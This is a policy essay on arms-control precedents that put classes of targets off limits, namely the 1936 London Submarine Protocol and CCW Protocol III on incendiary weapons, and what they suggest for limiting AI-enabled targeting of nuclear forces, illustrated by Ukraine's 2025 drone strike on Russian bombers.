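# Arms control precedents for putting classes of targets off limits, and their lessons for AI-enabled targeting of nuclear infrastructure

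## Nuclear-related targets and what AI changes about finding them

Arms control mostly limits which weapons states may build, test or deploy. A smaller set of rules, called category limits here, restricts what they may attack. Some put a class of site off limits altogether, while others forbid using one weapon or technology against one kind of target. States have written category limits for merchant ships, cultural monuments and nuclear power stations, among other things. A newer idea is to limit AI-enabled targeting of nuclear installations, meaning the use of artificial intelligence to detect, identify, track, select or engage them, whether or not a human approves the strike. Judging that idea requires knowing what the installations are and how much AI helps an attacker, and a Ukrainian operation in 2025 is relevant to both questions.

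### Operation Spider's Web

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service, the SBU, attacked Russia's long-range bombers at their airfields. Kateryna Bondar reconstructs the operation in *How Ukraine’s Operation “Spider’s Web” Redefines Asymmetric Warfare*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Over some 18 months Ukrainian agents smuggled small drones into Russia, hid them in wooden cabins and got Russian lorry drivers, who did not know what they were carrying, to park near the bases. The cabin roofs opened by remote control and the drones flew out. They hit four bases, one of them in Siberia, more than 4,000 km from Ukraine. A fifth load blew up on the road, according to *Operation Spiderweb* (2025), an analysis by the defence-intelligence company Janes.

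Ukraine said it had hit 41 Russian aircraft. Janes matched video of the attack against satellite images taken before and after, and counted 12 aircraft destroyed, two damaged and eight possibly damaged. Eleven of the 12 were bombers. Masao Dahlgren and Lachlan MacKenzie's *Ukraine’s Drone Swarms Are Destroying Russian Nuclear Bombers. What Happens Now?* (CSIS) puts the Russian bomber fleet at 126, so the confirmed loss is about 9 per cent. Adding every damaged or possibly damaged bomber brings it to 15 per cent. President Zelenskyy claimed 34 per cent, though he may have been counting a smaller fleet.

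Accounts of AI's part in the attack differ. Dahlgren and MacKenzie write that drones located and struck targets independently, using AI trained to recognise Russian aircraft. Bondar writes that pilots flew the drones over Russian mobile-phone networks, while an open-source autopilot kept them steady through the signal delay. AI probably helped with the aim. Planners reportedly used old Soviet bombers in Ukrainian museums to train image-recognition software on weak points such as fuel tanks. But Bondar knows of no public confirmation that any drone carried out an AI-assisted strike autonomously. The SBU, quoted by Janes, said that some drones lost signal and continued "using artificial intelligence along a preplanned route", and that the warhead went off on contact with a designated target. That sounds more like a navigation fallback than software choosing which aircraft to hit, so Bondar's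 reading seems better. Still, if the fallback worked as the SBU says, software finished some of these attacks with no pilot in contact.

Ukraine's attack raised nuclear concerns because some of the aircraft, which Russia was using to fire conventional cruise missiles at Ukraine, can also fire nuclear ones. Russian doctrine's conditions for nuclear use include attacks on critical infrastructure whose loss "would disrupt response actions by nuclear forces". Keith Kellogg, President Trump's envoy for Ukraine, said the risk was "going way up", according to Reuters' *Trump envoy says risk levels 'going way up'* (2025). His reason, given more fully in Meduza's *Trump’s special envoy warns Ukraine’s ‘bold attack’ on Russian air bases* (2025), was that Ukraine had struck "part of their national survival system".

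Russia made no visible change to its nuclear posture after the attack. Dahlgren and MacKenzie note that it had reacted mildly before when Ukraine used its own drones to hit nuclear-capable aircraft, and more sharply when it perceived Western help, as after the 2024 strikes on its early-warning radars. *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence*, an essay from Stanford, treats it as alarming that Moscow's long-standing threat did not stop Kyiv. A commentary for the Atlantic Council instead concludes that people exaggerate the danger of conventional attacks turning nuclear, but one attack on the least important part of an arsenal is weak evidence for that.

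### What counts as nuclear-related infrastructure

Bombers are one of many kinds of nuclear-related targets. Sorted by function, these targets fall into four groups, which differ in legal status and in how hard they are to find.

| Group | Examples | Lawful target in war? | How hard to find |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forces | Silos, mobile launchers, submarines, bombers | Yes | Silos and air bases: easy. Launchers on patrol: hard. Submarines at sea: very hard |
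| Warning and command | Radars, satellites, command posts, radio links | Generally yes, with care where civilians use the same system | Mostly easy; airborne and mobile posts are harder |
| Warhead stores | Depots at or near bases | Yes, but the strike must not cause excessive civilian harm | Sites easy, contents uncertain |
| Civilian reactors and fuel facilities | Power stations, enrichment and reprocessing plants | No, unless military use changes their status | Easy; their locations are public |

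The legal test comes from Article 52 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, and states that have not joined the Protocol broadly accept it as customary law. An attacker may strike an object only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage. A bomber that flew a raid last night easily meets both conditions. Hoffmann (2025), in *Did Ukraine Undermine Russia's Strategic Deterrent?*, has no doubt that Ukraine was within its rights to strike such bombers. The test makes no exception for weapons that are nuclear or that a rival's sense of security depends on.

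Even when a target passes the test, the attacker must take precautions and must not cause civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain. A strike on a warhead store that would scatter plutonium over a town could therefore be unlawful, even though the store is a military objective. Civilian reactors are civilian objects by default, and the Protocol gives nuclear power stations extra protection. Fuel plants cause the most argument because the same centrifuges can enrich uranium for a power station or for a bomb, and an attacker and an owner will rarely agree on which is happening.

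The warning and command group, usually called NC3 (nuclear command, control and communications), covers the systems that warn of attack and carry orders to nuclear forces. The United States alone has more than 150 of these systems, from infrared satellites that detect the heat of a missile launch to buried command posts. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired US Air Force general, adds that a "staggering number" of ordinary military networks and sensors feed into them or could. So an attacker may damage a nuclear warning system while intending only to blind a conventional air defence.

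### Second strike, counterforce and dual use

A second strike is a state's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. If both sides have one, attacking first is suicidal, and deterrence between nuclear powers rests mainly on that. Counterforce is the attempt to remove that ability by attacking the enemy's nuclear forces. In a 2026 interview with the 80,000 Hours podcast, Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment described three ways to prevent retaliation. An attacker could destroy the whole arsenal at once, cut the links that would carry the order to retaliate, or build missile defences good enough to stop whatever survives. It could also combine them, so that a small failure in one matters less.

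By this measure Spider's Web did very little. Hoffmann estimates that bombers make up about a tenth of Russia's deployed strategic delivery vehicles. They are slow to launch, easy to damage and parked together, and he doubts that Russia expects them to survive a full nuclear war. It relies on its submarines and road-mobile missiles to survive one. Sinking one missile submarine in dock would have been much more serious. Starchak (2025), in *Ukraine’s Drone Attack on Russia’s Strategic Aviation Has Broader Implications*, expects that Russia could make up the loss by strengthening the other parts of its nuclear forces, with no working inspection system to show outsiders how.

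The bombers were also dual-use, with both nuclear and conventional roles. Russia does not keep a separate nuclear bomber fleet. The crews who fire conventional Kh-101 missiles at Ukraine also train to fire the nuclear version, the Kh-102, and the difference between the two missions appears only when the weapon is loaded. The United States, by contrast, has removed the nuclear role from all its B-1B bombers and part of its B-52H fleet. A ban on attacking nuclear bombers would be easier to apply to an air force that separates them from conventional ones.

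### What AI adds, step by step

Attacking something that moves or hides takes a chain of tasks, and AI helps with each to a different degree.

The first step in finding nuclear-related targets is sorting the intelligence, because satellites, aircraft and listening posts collect more than analysts can examine. A model trained on pictures of missile launchers can go through the images, discard nearly all of them and leave a short list for people to check. Winter-Levy considers this task well suited to AI and points out that training pictures are not hard to get, since China parades its launchers through Beijing.

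Cueing means using a hint from one sensor to decide where to point another. For example, a radar satellite might detect a heavy vehicle on a back road. Software then compares the place and time with intercepted radio traffic and earlier patrols, and directs a camera there. Cueing helps mainly by reducing the area to search. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) describes algorithms that merge several sources quickly enough to follow targets in near real time.

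Tracking means recognizing that a truck in one image is the same truck seen in the previous image. *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles* (Li 2007) explains how planners of an American space-radar system intended to do this. Software would project a vehicle forward along its road at its estimated speed, and at each junction it would place a predicted track on every road leading out. The number of possible tracks grows quickly. AI might help most here, because a model that has learned how launcher convoys behave could discard many of these tracks, provided the convoys continue to behave the same way.

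In the next stage, guidance, a weapon can receive new coordinates in flight, or recognise its target in the last seconds, as some of the Ukrainian drones may have done.

Finding software flaws requires no physical search. An attacker would use them to get into the computers behind nuclear warning and command. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, cites the ability of Anthropic's model Mythos to find such flaws. He thinks an outright hack of a nuclear warning system is unlikely, and expects AI-found flaws to be more useful for confusing or delaying the people who depend on the system. Winter-Levy calls this kind of attack the most uncertain part of the subject. An intruder has to stay inside the network undetected, cannot test the attack on the real system, and may set off the war it hoped to win if the other side notices.

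Most of this technology can find conventional weapons, such as rocket launchers, just as well as nuclear ones. Paul Bracken argued in FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) that the United States, China and Russia use the hunt for mobile missiles as a model project for combining AI, cyber operations and data analysis with their weapons.

### One launcher on a road

A simple calculation shows how much depends on timing. Suppose a satellite sees a missile launcher and then loses it. If the launcher can drive at speed *v* in any direction, then after a time *t* it is somewhere inside a circle of radius *vt*, whose area is π(*vt*)². Li uses the same reasoning, and gives a 100-kiloton warhead a lethal radius of 2.875 km against a launcher. Allowing for overlap, one warhead covers about 16.5 square km. For a launcher doing 60 km/h:

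| Time since last seen | Radius | Area | Warheads needed to cover it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 minute | 1 km | 3 square km | 1 |
| 10 minutes | 10 km | 314 square km | 19 |
| 30 minutes | 30 km | about 2,800 square km | about 170 |
| 1 hour | 60 km | about 11,300 square km | about 680 |

The area the launcher could be in grows with the square of the delay, so a delay six times as long means an area 36 times as large. At ten minutes, an attacker with a large arsenal could destroy the launcher by striking the whole area. At an hour, it would need 680 warheads to destroy one launcher, and the last US–Russian treaty cap on deployed strategic warheads was 1,550 a side. Real launchers mostly keep to roads, which roughly halves the warhead figures at the road density Li assumed for China but does not change the pattern.

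A mobile launcher can keep moving until the weapon lands. Li allows 14 minutes for a submarine-launched missile to fly 4,000 km, so a launcher travelling at 60 km/h could be anywhere in about 600 square km on impact, even if it was seen when the missile was fired, unless the attacker keeps tracking it and can redirect the missile. Hitting it with a conventional weapon is harder still, because such weapons kill within tens of metres and a launcher at that speed covers 50 metres in three seconds.

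AI can save minutes between taking a satellite image and acting on it, but it can't fill gaps in satellite coverage. According to Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, radar satellites now pass over a given region about every 30 minutes. A launcher crew that knows the schedule can drive between passes and park under cover before the next one, so the attacker's last sighting may be days old. Closing the gaps would take more satellites. In *Hide and Seek*, a 2021 MIT doctoral thesis, MacDonald simulated the problem and found that a radar system able to track launchers would need 50 or more satellites and cost a few hundred billion dollars.

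Even an unbroken ring of satellites can fail to see a mobile missile launcher. Li calculated that a row of three-storey buildings beside the road leaves a radar satellite less than one chance in four of seeing the launcher, and that trees on both sides leave it almost none. Radar that detects movement also loses a vehicle when it stops. MacDonald argues in an abstract for CISAC's *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space* (2023) that simple operating habits are enough to keep mobile missiles safe today.

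All this assumes that the launchers are out on the road. In peacetime Russia and China keep them in garrisons at known locations, so a surprise attack would not require tracking them.

### Whether AI can threaten a second strike

Pimpale argues that AI could make a disarming strike possible by lowering the cost of the satellites, underwater drones and interceptors it requires. In his view, that cost is the obstacle, not physics. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor to stop it costs $10 million, the defence has to spend far more than the attacker. If AI does most of the design and engineering work and the interceptor falls to $100,000, the defence spends less, and a country with a long lead in AI could build tens of thousands of interceptors along with enough radar and laser-sensing satellites to search the oceans for submarines. That example assumes a hundredfold fall in the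 interceptor's cost, but he expects AI to make possible a cut of about tenfold by the mid-2030s, which would only make the interceptor as cheap as the missile.

The tenfold cost reduction is the weak point in Pimpale's argument. He supports it with the financial accounts of two rocket companies, where research and administration make up roughly 50 to 70 per cent of spending. If AI did all of that work at no cost, total costs would fall two- or threefold. A tenfold reduction would also require cutting the cost of building the hardware, including materials and testing, by more than two thirds. Pimpale argues that component prices can also fall a long way, since much of what a buyer pays for is engineering time. But he names the step from prototype to mass production as his largest uncertainty in submarine detection, and he accepts that no country today could find all of another's submarines.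 He foresees a period of perhaps a few years in which the attacker fields new sensors faster than the defender can respond.

The sceptics Rafael Loss and Joseph Johnson argue, according to a summary in War on the Rocks, that the available training examples are too poor for AI to identify hidden nuclear forces reliably, and that nothing can make up for this. Their objection may not last. The parade footage is one source of examples, and AI researchers told RAND, an American research institute, in 2017 that better simulation would reduce the need for real ones.

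The argument from submarines is stronger. Seawater blocks radar and nearly all other electromagnetic signals, so searchers depend mostly on sound, and modern submarines are quieter than the sea around them. Winter-Levy stresses that an attacker must find every submarine at the same time, because a single one may carry as many as 200 warheads. But from the 1960s to the 1980s the US Navy could often follow Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the Atlantic. The United States therefore once had a window of the kind Pimpale describes, though it never used it to attack.

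The sceptics' strongest argument is about countermeasures, because it does not depend on AI staying weak. A defender can hang netting over roads, build decoys or play recordings of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker without having AI as good as the attacker's. Pimpale largely concedes this for launchers, accepting that a defender could put up radar-blocking mesh and decoys within months. But he argues that an attacker who builds the sensors in secret can strike before the mesh goes up. His scenario therefore depends as much on secrecy as on AI, and the project to be kept secret involves a great many satellites.

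On present evidence, the sceptics are more likely to be right about the next several years, though their case weakens if one country's lead in AI becomes very large very quickly. Lalwani and Winter-Levy accept that a sudden leap in AI could change this conclusion.

The dispute over whether AI can track an enemy's nuclear launchers may matter less than it seems. *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018) reports on RAND workshops that brought nuclear specialists and AI researchers together. One group, mostly nuclear specialists, decided that AI could learn to track the launchers. Another, which included a leading expert on generating fake images, thought that the hiding side would always be able to fool it. The paper's main conclusion, that a tracking system "needs only to be perceived as capable to be destabilizing", holds either way. A state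 that fears for its missiles may adopt launch on warning, firing before the incoming warheads land, and false alarms then become far more dangerous. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Stockholm peace institute SIPRI, predicts the same reaction. Horowitz adds that people often believe new technologies work better than they do for a period, so an attacker might gamble on a tracking system that would fail.

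### Three ways to write a rule, and two reasons to want one

A rule against any of this could apply to a weapon, a target or a pairing of the two. A rule on weapons could restrict software that selects targets with no human involved, whatever those targets are. Armies want that software for ordinary fighting, so states would give up a lot by agreeing. A rule on targets could put missile submarines off limits to every weapon, and nobody would need to define AI. A rule on a pairing could ban the use of AI to track missile submarines but let armies use the same software to look for tanks. States would give up less, but an inspector would have to establish what a program had been used to look for.

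The reasons for wanting a rule also differ. A humanitarian rule is meant to protect civilians, and would most obviously cover reactors whose destruction would contaminate a region. A strategic rule is meant to preserve a rival's ability to retaliate, on the theory that a state confident in that ability has no reason to fire early. It would most obviously cover submarines, mobile launchers and command systems, all of which are lawful targets. These aims can conflict. For example, a strategic rule covering Russia's nuclear-capable bombers would have protected a small part of its deterrent, but also aircraft that were firing missiles at Ukrainian cities.

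## Rules for one weapon against one kind of target: submarines and incendiaries

The London Submarine Protocol of 1936 restricts how submarines may attack merchant ships. Protocol III of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), adopted in 1980, restricts attacks with incendiary weapons in places where civilians are concentrated. Neither protocol stops a state from owning the weapon, and neither protects enemy warships or troops in open country. The submarine rule broke down within weeks of the start of the Second World War. The incendiary rule is still in use, though armies have found ways around it and some have ignored it.

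### The submarine rule of 1936

In April 1917, soon after Germany allowed its submarines to attack merchant ships without warning, they sank about 860,000 tons of shipping. To prevent a repeat, the naval powers drafted a treaty at the Washington conference of 1921–22 that barred submarines from attacking commerce at all. France never ratified it, so it never took effect. Article 22 of the London Naval Treaty of 1930 was more modest. When most of that treaty was about to expire in 1936, the signatories copied the article word for word into a separate document with no end date and invited other states to join. Germany joined within weeks. lagen.nu's *Procès-verbal on Submarine Warfare of the Treaty of London, 1936* (1936), an entry in a Swedish legal database, lists 53 parties.

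Some states gave up nothing by joining. The UK government's *UK Depositary Status List* includes Afghanistan, Austria and Czechoslovakia, none of which had a coast. Britain had far more to gain because it depended on imported food and fuel, and it had argued at both conferences for abolishing submarines. The rule was worded in humanitarian terms, but it also favoured countries with large merchant fleets over countries that might want to starve them.

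Article 22, which lagen.nu reproduces, requires submarines to follow the same law as surface warships when they deal with merchant ships. In particular, no warship may sink or disable a merchant ship before putting its passengers, crew and papers in a place of safety, unless the ship persistently refuses to stop when properly summoned or actively resists a search. Lifeboats count as a place of safety only if the weather is good enough and either land or another ship is close by.

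This was old law for surface warships. A 1932 article for the U.S. Naval Institute describes how it worked. A warship could use force to stop a merchant ship, which its men then searched. The captor was normally supposed to take the ship to port, where a prize court would rule on the capture. It could instead sink an enemy ship if, for example, it could not spare a prize crew or feared that the enemy would retake the ship, but it had to remove the people on board first. Neutral ships were almost immune from sinking, and a captor that could not bring one to port usually had to let it go.

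### What obeying the rule cost a submarine

A submarine's main advantage is concealment, which a commander had to give up to obey Article 22. He had to surface, order the ship to stop, send men across to read its papers and wait while everyone aboard got off. Few warships were weaker than a submarine on the surface. A single shell through the pressure hull could stop it from diving, and it was slower than the destroyers that might come to the ship's aid. A German Type VII, the most common U-boat of the Second World War, had a crew of about 45, too few to spare a prize crew, and no room for a liner's passengers.

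The lifeboat clause made the rules even harder for submarines to obey. In 1935, after Germany promised Britain that it would follow the 1930 rules, the *Manchester Guardian* predicted a good deal of legal argument. Its legal expert, quoted in a newspaper report headed *Treaty of London*, pointed out that the treaty required more than giving people time to reach the boats. In the middle of the Atlantic, with no land or other ship near, a commander had to let his target sail on if he could not take everyone aboard.

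Some commanders worked this way. Lothar von Arnauld de la Perière, the most successful submarine commander of either world war, sank 194 ships between 1916 and 1918, and he stopped most of them first and let the crews take to their boats. Early in October 1939 the German submarine U-35 sank the Greek freighter *Diamantis*, took its 28 men aboard and landed them in Ireland. So the rule could be followed. But these methods worked best against a lone ship that could not fight back, with no enemy aircraft nearby, and merchant ships were about to become much more dangerous to stop.

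### How merchant ships became part of the navy

Article 22 does not define "merchant ship". Lawyers at the 1930 conference recorded that the term did not cover a ship taking part in hostilities, but they did not settle what counted as taking part. Once war came, several measures Britain took to protect its shipping made that question hard to avoid.

The Admiralty put guns on merchant ships. A gun fitted for defence can sink a surfaced submarine just as well as one fitted for attack, and a commander looking through a periscope cannot tell what the ship's crew intends. The United States later armed its merchant ships too, and its *Wartime Instructions* required the master to agree with the commander of the ship's armed guard, before sailing, on who would man the guns, keep lookout and handle messages.

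Convoys made it physically impossible for a submarine to stop and search a ship, because the escort would attack any submarine that surfaced. Older naval law had already treated sailing under enemy escort as a form of resistance.

Radio may have done the most to weaken the distinction between merchant ships and warships. British instructions dating from 1938 told merchant captains to report the position of any submarine they saw. These reports brought destroyers and aircraft to attack the submarine, so even a freighter with an ordinary cargo served as a lookout for the Royal Navy. On 1 October 1939 the Admiralty went further and announced that it had told merchant ships to ram U-boats where they could.

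Each measure made sense for a country that expected Germany to break the rule, but it also gave Germany a respectable argument that the ship in question had lost its protection. That protection depended on how merchant ships behaved, so when Britain changed their behavior, for good reasons, it weakened the protocol without renouncing it.

### The *Athenia*, the Pacific and the Dönitz judgment

On 3 September 1939, about eight hours after Britain declared war, the submarine U-30 torpedoed the British liner *Athenia* north-west of Ireland without warning. The ship was carrying more than 1,400 people to Canada. More than 110 died, including 28 Americans. The German navy had ordered its submarines to follow the prize rules. U-30's commander, Fritz-Julius Lemp, later said he had mistaken the darkened, zigzagging liner for an armed merchant cruiser, which would have been a legitimate target.

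Germany denied responsibility, had the submarine's log altered and suggested that Winston Churchill had arranged the sinking himself. The protocol provided no inspectors or inquiry procedure, and the truth came out officially only at the Nuremberg trials. Britain took the sinking as proof that unrestricted submarine warfare had begun. German orders on 3 September did not allow it, but later orders soon did. Before the end of the month the German navy allowed force against ships that used their radios after being ordered to stop. In October it extended permission to darkened ships near Britain and then to nearly all enemy merchant ships. By August 1940 it had declared a zone around Britain in which submarines could sink almost any ship on sight, including neutral ones.

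The United States, an original signatory, abandoned the rule faster. On 7 December 1941, within hours of Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor, the chief of naval operations ordered unrestricted air and submarine warfare against Japan. American planners had already discussed such a campaign that year. By 1945 American submarines had sunk over 1,100 Japanese merchant ships, more than half of Japan's merchant losses. The campaign cut off an island economy's oil and raw materials, as Britain had feared would happen to its own.

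At Nuremberg, Allied prosecutors charged Karl Dönitz, who had commanded Germany's submarines and later its whole navy, with waging submarine warfare against the 1936 rules. The tribunal dealt separately with British ships, neutral ships and survivors:

- It declined to convict him for attacks on British armed merchant ships, citing the guns, the convoys, the position reports and the order to ram.
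- It found that sinking neutral ships without warning in declared zones broke the protocol. States had known about such zones from the previous war when they wrote the rule and had made no exception for them.
- It found that his orders not to rescue survivors also broke the protocol, though it did not find it proved that he had ordered their killing.

At Nuremberg, Admiral Karl Dönitz's lawyers argued that aircraft had made it too dangerous for submarines to rescue people from the merchant ships they sank. The judges accepted that this might be so, but held that a commander who could not rescue the people aboard a merchant ship could not sink it and should let it "pass harmless before his periscope".

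The tribunal did not count these breaches towards Dönitz's ten-year sentence, which he received for other crimes. It cited a British order of May 1940 to sink all ships on sight in the Skagerrak, the strait between Denmark and Norway, and written answers from Admiral Chester Nimitz confirming that the United States had fought an unrestricted campaign in the Pacific from its first day at war.

The tribunal treated armed British ships differently from neutral ones because it accepted that a merchant ship can do enough for a navy to lose its protection. Modern naval manuals have followed the judges by listing the conduct that has this effect. One reading of the judgment is that the victors could not punish a German for what they had done themselves, which explains the tribunal's sentence but not this distinction. The protocol remains in force, but it now mostly protects ships that sail alone,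 carry no serious weapons and do not report what they see.

### How Protocol III defines an incendiary weapon

Protocol III was also a response to the horrors of earlier wars. American incendiary bombs killed about 100,000 people in Tokyo in one night in March 1945. In the 1960s and 1970s, public anger over napalm in Vietnam led to a campaign for a ban, and governments sent experts to conferences in Lucerne in 1974 and Lugano in 1976. *Uncontrolled Burn* (2026), which Human Rights Watch wrote with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, reports that the experts agreed severe burns were probably the most painful kind of wound. Many states wanted to prohibit incendiaries completely, but Cold War politics made that unattainable, so they settled for restrictions on where armies may use them.

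Under the *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Incendiary Weapons* (1980), a weapon is incendiary if it is "primarily designed" to set fire to objects or burn people, using flame or heat from a chemical reaction. Napalm bombs and flamethrowers are standard examples. The protected place is a "concentration of civilians", which can be permanent or temporary: the inhabited part of a city, a village, a refugee camp, a column of evacuees or a group of nomads. Protected status therefore moves with the people, and an ordinary road has it while refugees are walking along it.

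What an army may do then depends on how it delivers the weapon.

| Target | Incendiaries dropped from the air | Incendiaries launched from the ground |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Civilians and civilian objects | Banned | Banned |
| Military objective within a concentration of civilians | Banned | Banned, unless the objective is clearly separated from the civilians and the attacker takes all feasible precautions |
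| Military objective away from civilians | Allowed | Allowed |
| Forests and other plant cover | Banned, unless they hide combatants or are themselves military objectives | Same as for air |

The ban on air-delivered incendiaries is unusually strong because it removes the standard weighing of civilian harm against military gain. If a barracks is inside a concentration of civilians, a state that has accepted the rule may not drop napalm on it, whatever its military value.

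The rule for ground-delivered incendiaries brings back case-by-case calculation. Its exception is hard to picture, since the military objective must lie within a concentration of civilians and also be clearly separated from it. A walled depot in the middle of a town might qualify, but the treaty sets no distance. Human Rights Watch's *Assessing the Problem* (2021) calls the difference between air and ground delivery arbitrary, and for the victim it is. Norwegian People's Aid's *Incendiary Weapons* traces the difference to Vietnam, where the photographs that shocked people were of napalm dropped from aircraft. It also had some technical basis, because a 1970s bomber could cover a whole neighbourhood with fire, whereas a flamethrower burns what its operator points it at. That reasoning does not apply well to modern rocket artillery, which can also spread fire over a wide area.

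### White phosphorus and the words "primarily designed"

White phosphorus ignites on contact with oxygen and burns at around 815°C. Armies fire it mainly to make smoke that hides their troops, but also to light up or mark targets. It causes deep burns on skin, and fragments left in a wound can reignite when a doctor exposes them to air. If the phosphorus enters the bloodstream, it can cause organ failure.

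Whether Protocol III covers a munition depends on what it was primarily designed to do, regardless of its effects on people or the gunner's intent. For example, the protocol does not apply to an artillery shell built to lay a smokescreen when a gun crew fires it over a field to hide advancing tanks. On the narrow reading, it still does not apply when the crew fires the same shell over houses to burn them, because the shell's design has not changed. Norwegian People's Aid, citing Human Rights Watch, attributes this reading to the United States among others. Other law still applies, including the general ban on attacking civilians, but an army that breaks it has not broken the special rule on incendiaries.

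The treaty's drafters reinforced the point with a list of exclusions, which covers munitions with only "incidental" incendiary effects and expressly mentions smoke and illumination rounds. So calling white phosphorus a loophole is a little misleading if it suggests an oversight. *Uncontrolled Burn* recounts that burn specialists told the delegates at Lucerne and Lugano that white phosphorus and napalm both caused unusually deep and painful wounds. States knew this and exempted smoke shells anyway, probably because their armies used them all the time.

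A test based on design has the advantage that officials can apply it before a war by looking at a weapon's specifications, and soldiers know in advance which shells come under special rules. A test based on effects would cover white phosphorus, but it might also cover ordinary explosives that start fires, which armies would strongly resist. Governments could avoid this by naming white phosphorus in the treaty, but they would then have to decide whether to allow its use for smokescreens away from civilians.

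Without a treaty rule, critics rely on general law. Human Rights Watch argues that bursting white phosphorus shells in the air over populated areas is indiscriminate, because the burning pieces fall over a wide area and nobody can aim them individually. A common American 155 mm shell releases 116 pieces. The organisation also appeals to the Martens Clause, an 1899 provision that protects people under "the principles of humanity" and the "dictates of public conscience" in cases that treaties do not cover. Lawyers disagree about whether the clause can make a weapon unlawful by itself. Britain told the International Court of Justice in the 1990s that it could not. The argument about indiscriminate attack is stronger because it rests on a rule that nearly every state accepts.

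### The American reservation

When the United States joined Protocol III in 2009, it reserved the right to use incendiaries, from the air or the ground, against military objectives in concentrations of civilians if it judged that they would cause fewer casualties or less collateral damage than other weapons. Norwegian People's Aid (2024), reporting on an expert round table, describes the reservation as having no clear limits on civilian harm and notes that 16 other parties, including American allies, rejected it.

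That description is too harsh, because the United States bound itself to compare incendiaries with other weapons and to take all feasible precautions. Incendiaries can also be the less harmful choice. The usual American example is a plant that makes chemical or biological weapons, where high explosive could scatter the contents over the surrounding town but a hot enough fire would destroy them. In such a case the protocol may forbid the attack that would kill the fewest people.

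The remaining objection is that the United States makes the comparison itself, in wartime, using intelligence it will probably not publish. The ban on air attack was valuable because it allowed no such judgments, and the reservation restores the ordinary weighing of harm against advantage.

### How the incendiary rule has fared

Human Rights Watch (2025) observes that large-scale air attacks with incendiary weapons have not occurred in recent years, and credits this to public outrage and changes in the law. But Human Rights Watch (2018) documented more than 90 incendiary attacks by the Syrian government and its Russian ally between November 2012 and the end of 2017. Syrian rescue workers said that an attack on the town of Kafr Batna in March 2018 killed at least 61 people and injured more than 200. Russia had joined Protocol III, but Syria had not.

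Russia and Ukraine have both joined the protocol. Since 2024, drones in Ukraine have dropped burning thermite, a metal mixture that burns hot enough to melt steel, on tree lines. The protocol allows this if soldiers are hiding in the trees and no civilians are near. In a paper for a CCW meeting, Ireland (2025) expressed concern about the reported use of incendiaries and similar weapons in Ukraine, Syria, Gaza and Lebanon.

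The best-documented recent cases involve white phosphorus in southern Lebanon. On 3 March 2026 Israeli forces fired at least two white phosphorus shells over homes in the town of Yohmor, according to *Uncontrolled Burn*, which checked eight images of the attack and its aftermath. Ahmad Baydoun of the Delft University of Technology verified that Israeli attacks used 33 such munitions in 22 incidents between March and May 2026. His archive contains 286 bursts since October 2023, though Human Rights Watch has not itself checked those from 2023 and 2024. Protocol III has no inspectors, so the main check on armies is matching videos and photographs to places on a map. This can establish where a shell burst, but it is harder to prove why the shell was fired.

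These cases provide less evidence about the effect of the words "primarily designed" than they seem to. Israel belongs to the CCW but has not accepted Protocol III, so a better definition would not have bound it. The definition matters more for the United States, which has accepted the protocol. US forces used white phosphorus in Iraq in 2004, before the United States accepted it, and again in 2017 as part of the coalition against Islamic State.

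### Attempts to reopen the protocol

States first returned to the subject of incendiaries in 2010, after Israel's heavy use of white phosphorus in Gaza. The CCW decides by consensus, which in practice gives every party a veto. Incendiaries had their own agenda item in 2017 and 2018, until Russia blocked its renewal. In 2021 Ireland proposed informal consultations on implementing the protocol and getting more states to join it. Cuba and Russia refused (Human Rights Watch, 2023), and Russia refused again in 2022 when Switzerland proposed consultations on behalf of five other states.

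These were requests for discussion, and no proposal to change the definition had reached negotiation. Austria and eight other states complained in their *Working Paper on Incendiary Weapons* (2024) that CCW meetings no longer had any dedicated space for the protocol. The 2025 annual meeting lasted 31 minutes and skipped its general debate, according to Reaching Critical Will, a group that monitors disarmament talks.

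The Seventh Review Conference, held in Geneva in November 2026, was the next real opportunity to change Protocol III. Several countries asked for dedicated discussions over the following year on the harm that incendiaries cause, especially white phosphorus. The request failed because a small number of countries opposed it, as Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch explained in Anadolu Agency's *Israel's use of white phosphorus in Gaza, Lebanon violates international law*. Protocol III therefore remains as states wrote it in 1980. The conference also declined to open treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons (Løvold, 2026, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*).

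*Uncontrolled Burn* urges governments to take the matter to the UN General Assembly or a separate conference, where no single country could block an agreement. States negotiated the landmine and cluster munition treaties outside the CCW for the same reason. A similar process could quickly produce a clearer definition, but the countries that value white phosphorus most could stay out, as the United States and Russia have done with both treaties.

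### What each rule asked armed forces to give up

Air forces lost fairly little capability under Protocol III. An air force that may not drop napalm on a headquarters in a city can drop high explosive on it, and guided bombs have made that option better since the 1970s. Armies kept their smoke shells, and all forces could still use incendiaries away from civilians. Germany in 1939 had no comparable replacement for the submarine. Its surface fleet was far too small to blockade Britain, and mines and aircraft could do only part of the job. A submarine that obeyed Article 22 was of little use against a defended merchant fleet. The United States was in a similar position in December 1941, with much of its Pacific battle fleet sunk or damaged and Japan's merchant ships within reach of its submarines.

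This difference probably explains much of why one rule collapsed and the other partly held. But the submarine rule faced a harder test, because it had to survive a world war between industrial powers, and no such powers have spent years bombing each other's cities since 1980. Syria also complicates the explanation, because Russia had guided bombs and its alliance with Damascus still used incendiaries. A good substitute makes restraint easier, but an attacker that wants to terrify a town may still choose incendiaries.

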